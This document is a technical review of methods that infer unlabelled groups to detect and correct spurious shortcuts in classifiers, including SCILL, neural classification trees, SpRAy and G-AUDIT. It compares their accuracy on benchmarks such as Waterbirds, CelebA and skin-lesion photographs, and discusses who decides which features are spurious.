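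The "label balance" criterion requires the classes to occur in the same proportions in every group. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's split to MultiNLI, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. A legitimate feature might make the first label four times as likely as the second when both are equally common. When that feature is present, the odds of the first label are $4 \times 2.87 \approx 11.5$ to 1 in the first group, a probability of 92%, and $4 \times 0.17 = 0.68$ to 1 in the second, a probability of 40%. Because the relation between feature and label differs between the groups, the training penalises a feature it ought to keep.

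They tested the first criterion on handwritten digits with both a colour cue and a patch cue, where random label flips limited a shape-based rule to about 75%. All figures here are test accuracies, with settings chosen on ordinary validation data. EIIL scored 50.6%, the same as ERM. Replacing EIIL's inferred groups with the exact majority and minority groups didn't help (50.7%), so errors in the inferred groups did not explain the low accuracy.

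Their own method, SCILL, keeps splitting the data by the reference model's output until the output no longer predicts the label within any part, and then reweights the classes so that every part has the same class balance. It scored 62.5% on the digits. It scored 69.1% on a set of sentence pairs built so that word overlap misleads, against 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM, with scores varying by one to three points between runs.

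SCILL meets both criteria only if the reference model relies purely on the spurious features. For the sentence pairs, the reference model was a classifier trained on hand-crafted syntactic features, so someone had to suspect in advance that syntax was spurious. For the digits, it was an ordinary network trained with ERM, which worked because the spurious cues predicted the label better than shape did.

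### A tree of easy and hard examples

Just Train Twice uses its list once and then discards it. The June 2026 method, neural classification trees, makes the split part of the model:

1. Train a network to predict the class, starting from one that already recognises ordinary photographs if the task involves photographs.
2. Divide each class into an "easy" part, which the network got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. Two classes become four labels.
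3. Add a new output for each of the four labels and retrain, with an extra loss term that keeps the original class predictions accurate.
4. Repeat if that helps, up to three rounds of training in total.

For a new image, the output with the highest score gives both a class and a position in the tree, such as "landbird, hard". The developer supplies only images and class labels, and the resulting classifier also assigns each new image to an unnamed group.

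After one split, the hard landbird branch contained 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch contained 74% of the waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the hard blond branch contained 73% of the blond men. These percentages measure how much of each minority group a branch captures, not the group's share of the branch. The easy blond branch kept 74.2% of the blond women. If the rest went to the hard blond branch, it would contain about 5,900 women and 1,000 men, given the group sizes in the training set. Men would make up 15% of that branch, compared with 6% of all blond people, but most of the branch would still be women.

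Like Just Train Twice, the method assumes that minority examples are hard to learn, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* acknowledges that it fails if they are easy. In heat maps for a few images per branch, the easy branches highlighted the water and the hard branches highlighted the bird, as hoped. This is weak evidence, because heat maps readily highlight conspicuous objects whether or not a network uses them.

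### Example images and clustered heat maps

A developer who suspects a particular cue, such as a watermark, but has no annotations can collect some images that show it and some that don't. A linear classifier trained to separate the features of the two sets yields a direction in feature space, called a concept activation vector. Scoring every training image along that direction gives an estimated attribute value, which can be crossed with the class label to form groups. This assumes that the network's features encode the concept roughly linearly. Delzer and Bender add that the example images should all come from one class. Otherwise the direction also captures the difference between the classes, and removing that direction would damage the core feature.

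Some methods use the direction without forming groups. P-ClArC projects it out of the network's features, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) helps when nobody knows which spurious cue to look for. It computes a heat map for every training image and clusters images with similar maps, assuming that each cluster reflects a different way of reaching the answer. A person then inspects the clusters, decides which ones rest on a spurious cue, and labels their images accordingly, which gives every image an attribute value.

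Delzer and Bender measured how accurate these values are in their reproducibility study of April 2026. They used the follicle images as they were, and each of the other datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the "both classes" version, the cue matched the label for 98% of each class, leaving ten exceptions per class. In the "one class" version, the cue's two values were equally common in one class, and the cue took the same value in 98% of the other, leaving ten exceptions in total. The table shows how many of the images that SpRAy marked as exceptions were actually exceptions.

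| Dataset | Cue | Exceptions in both classes | Exceptions in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | brightness of the background | 10 of 10, and 9 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Smiling faces | opacity of a watermark | 6 of 30, and 7 of 12 | no usable clusters |
| Blond hair | gender | no usable clusters | no usable clusters |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | colour cast of the hospital | 8 of 11 in one class, nothing usable in the other | 9 of 11 |
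| Ovarian follicles | size | 76% and 63% | (one version only) |

Only the synthetic squares gave consistently accurate labels. The good results on other data overstate how well the method works, because the researchers already knew the spurious cue. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they drew the clusters by hand on plots of the data, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue, or whether there was one, would have got the same results.

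SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a cue other than the designated one. A few of the tissue slides from one hospital had a black bar across part of the image, and in the "both classes" version these slides were all of healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the slides by the bar instead of by colour cast. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. The study counts these groupings as errors, but both cues may be real, unplanned shortcuts that a developer would want to know about. Delzer and Bender had no annotations to check whether they were.

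They then corrected the same biased networks twice, once using the true group labels and once using SpRAy's. The figures below are gains in accuracy, averaged with equal weight over the four groups and then over the five dataset versions where SpRAy's labels were good enough to try. The uncorrected networks averaged 63.7% accuracy.

| Correction | Gain with true groups | Gain with SpRAy's groups |
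|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 5.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Group DRO | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| P-ClArC | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 21.3 | needs no groups |

The averages show a modest loss, but they leave out the four versions where there was nothing to correct with, and they hide some bad individual results. On the "one class" tissue slides, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with the true groups, but lowered it to 38.6% with SpRAy's. On the smiling faces, RR-ClArC's accuracy averaged over the groups fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. Elsewhere the imperfect labels gave slightly better results than the true ones, probably by luck, since the validation data had only two examples of each rare group.

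Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses feedback on individual images instead of groups. A generative model edits each training image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. It's an open question how well an expert would judge thousands of edited images. The method did not help on the "one class" tissue slides.

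### Choosing settings without groups

Most of these methods train without annotations but still use them to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* lists which methods use them this way, along with worst-group accuracies taken mostly from earlier papers.

| Method | Attribute annotations used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
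| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| EIIL | validation | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| ExMap (clusters heat maps) | none | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification tree | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ERM | none | 63.3% | 40.3% |

How the settings are chosen matters because they include how long to train the first network and how much weight to give its errors. In the digit experiment of Chen and colleagues, EIIL's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 63.6% when they chose its settings on data from the test distribution instead of data like the training set. That is a bigger improvement than SCILL made over EIIL in the same column of results.

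Annotating a validation set takes little work. Ghosal and Li reached 89.2% on Waterbirds with annotations for only about 60 validation images. If a person can see the cue, labeling that many images takes perhaps an hour, so a developer worried about a specific cue seems to have little reason not to do it.

The other reply is to tune on inferred groups. The tree method groups the validation images by the branch they land in, then uses the lowest group accuracy to choose settings and decide when to stop splitting. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports that this inferred worst-group accuracy closely tracks the true one on its benchmarks, and the method's scores in the table are good for one with no annotations. ExMap's scores are also good, which suggests that clustering heat maps can work when the minority has hundreds of examples rather than ten.

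I would trust this less on a new dataset, where a poor split could also hide its own failures. When Chen and colleagues chose settings by performance across the inferred groups, SCILL reached 67.5% on the digits, but EIIL stayed at 51.0%. Each benchmark in the table also has one strong, known cue. On a set of skin photographs with a weaker cue, the tree's AUC was 0.959 and ERM's was 0.957.

### Ranking the attributes that are on record

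Sometimes many attributes are recorded, and the difficulty is knowing which to use. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, which ranks the attributes before anyone trains the classifier itself. It takes the images, class labels and recorded attributes, and gives each attribute two scores.

Utility measures how much knowing the attribute $A$ tells one about the label $Y$. It is the mutual information

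$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with an adjustment for agreement by chance. Detectability measures how well a network can read the attribute from the image. The researchers train a separate network to predict it and compute $\mathrm{MI}(A;\hat{A})$ between the true and predicted values, always on images that the network hasn't seen. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. A hospital code that predicts the disease does no harm if nothing in the image gives it away.

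When the disease affects the image, as a tumour does, an attribute correlated with the disease could look detectable merely because the disease is visible. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate attribute network within each class. When the image content determines the label instead, G-AUDIT skips this step, because holding the label fixed could create an association that doesn't otherwise exist.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

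| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The images' original height and width were detectable even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. They suggest that image size stands in for the type of camera or the clinic, which leaves other traces in the picture. This result is useful because few developers would have thought of crossing the label with image height.

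The raw scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared between datasets. To translate them into a drop in AUC, the researchers insert an artificial mark that is fully detectable and has the same utility as the real attribute. They then train a classifier and test it on images where the mark points to the wrong answer. For the top three attributes, the AUC falls by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, since no real attribute is perfectly detectable or reverses completely.

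They also audited 5,201 passages from medical records, where the task is to recognise language that stigmatises patients. For two of the three kinds of stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex, although a developer worried about fairness would naturally have grouped by race. But the specialties overlap with demographics. All the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

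G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. Dermatologists often lay a ruler beside a suspicious mole, and a model can learn to use the ruler as a cue for cancer, but the table includes neither rulers nor the coloured patches that appear mostly beside benign lesions. In the tree experiments, which used photographs from the same collection, the easy benign branch contained 99.7% of the benign lesions with a patch. An audit of records and a method that works from errors can therefore find different things in the same data, so it makes sense to try both.

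The utility score is also computed separately for each attribute, so a cue that predicts the label only in combination with another would score zero. A utility of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour isn't a shortcut to the label in this collection. A network could still do badly on darker skin because the training data contains too few examples of it.

Drenkow and colleagues point out that a causally relevant feature can also score highly on both measures, so someone who knows the field has to decide which high-ranking attributes are spurious. This is easy for year of collection but harder for age, because the risk of skin cancer rises with age and a doctor would take it into account.

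### Who decides what is spurious

Researchers disagree about whether recovering the missing group labels is the right goal. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) argues that these labels come from outside the model and may not reflect the bias it has learned. Without using group labels, its method compares how strongly each feature responds to misclassified and to correctly classified images in each class. It sets a feature to zero if its median response is higher for the misclassified images, then refits the last layer.

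Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, argue that attributes inferred from a model's behaviour may not correspond to real factors such as colour or gender. They use a generative model to break each image into separate visual concepts, train a simple classifier on those concepts, and treat the ones that drive its most confident answers as spurious. But a core feature that is easy to learn would also drive confident answers, so their method still assumes that easily learned cues are spurious, as do the methods it is meant to improve on.

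Both complaints seem right to me, because they concern different questions. A network's behaviour is evidence about which cue it uses, but whether it should use that cue depends on the task, which can't be determined from the training data. In the coloured digits, for instance, colour predicts the label better than shape does. Suppose one developer wants to classify digits by shape, but has noisy labels and colours that happen to correlate with them. Another wants to classify them by colour and has some labelling mistakes. Both could have exactly the same images and labels. Just Train Twice would give extra weight to the images where colour disagrees with the label, pushing its second network towards shape. That would help the first developer, but for the second it would give extra weight to the labelling mistakes.

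Any method that uses only images and labels must give these two developers the same groups, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that some prior knowledge of the spurious correlation is necessary when the groups are unknown. Methods that seem to work without such knowledge assume that whatever a network learns most easily is spurious. This is often true in benchmarks because researchers tend to build them that way.

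Inferring groups therefore moves the decision about which features are spurious to a later step. With SpRAy, the person who looks at the clusters decides, and with concept vectors, whoever picks the example images does. With Just Train Twice, the decision is built into the validation set's annotations. Deciding later usually takes much less work, since people judge a handful of clusters or annotate 60 images instead of a whole training set. The decision can also be better informed, because a person who sees a cluster of slides with black bars doesn't need to have thought of black bars beforehand. A fully automatic pipeline is riskier, because a developer can adopt the rule that easy cues are spurious without noticing, and then apply it to a task where the easy feature is the right one.
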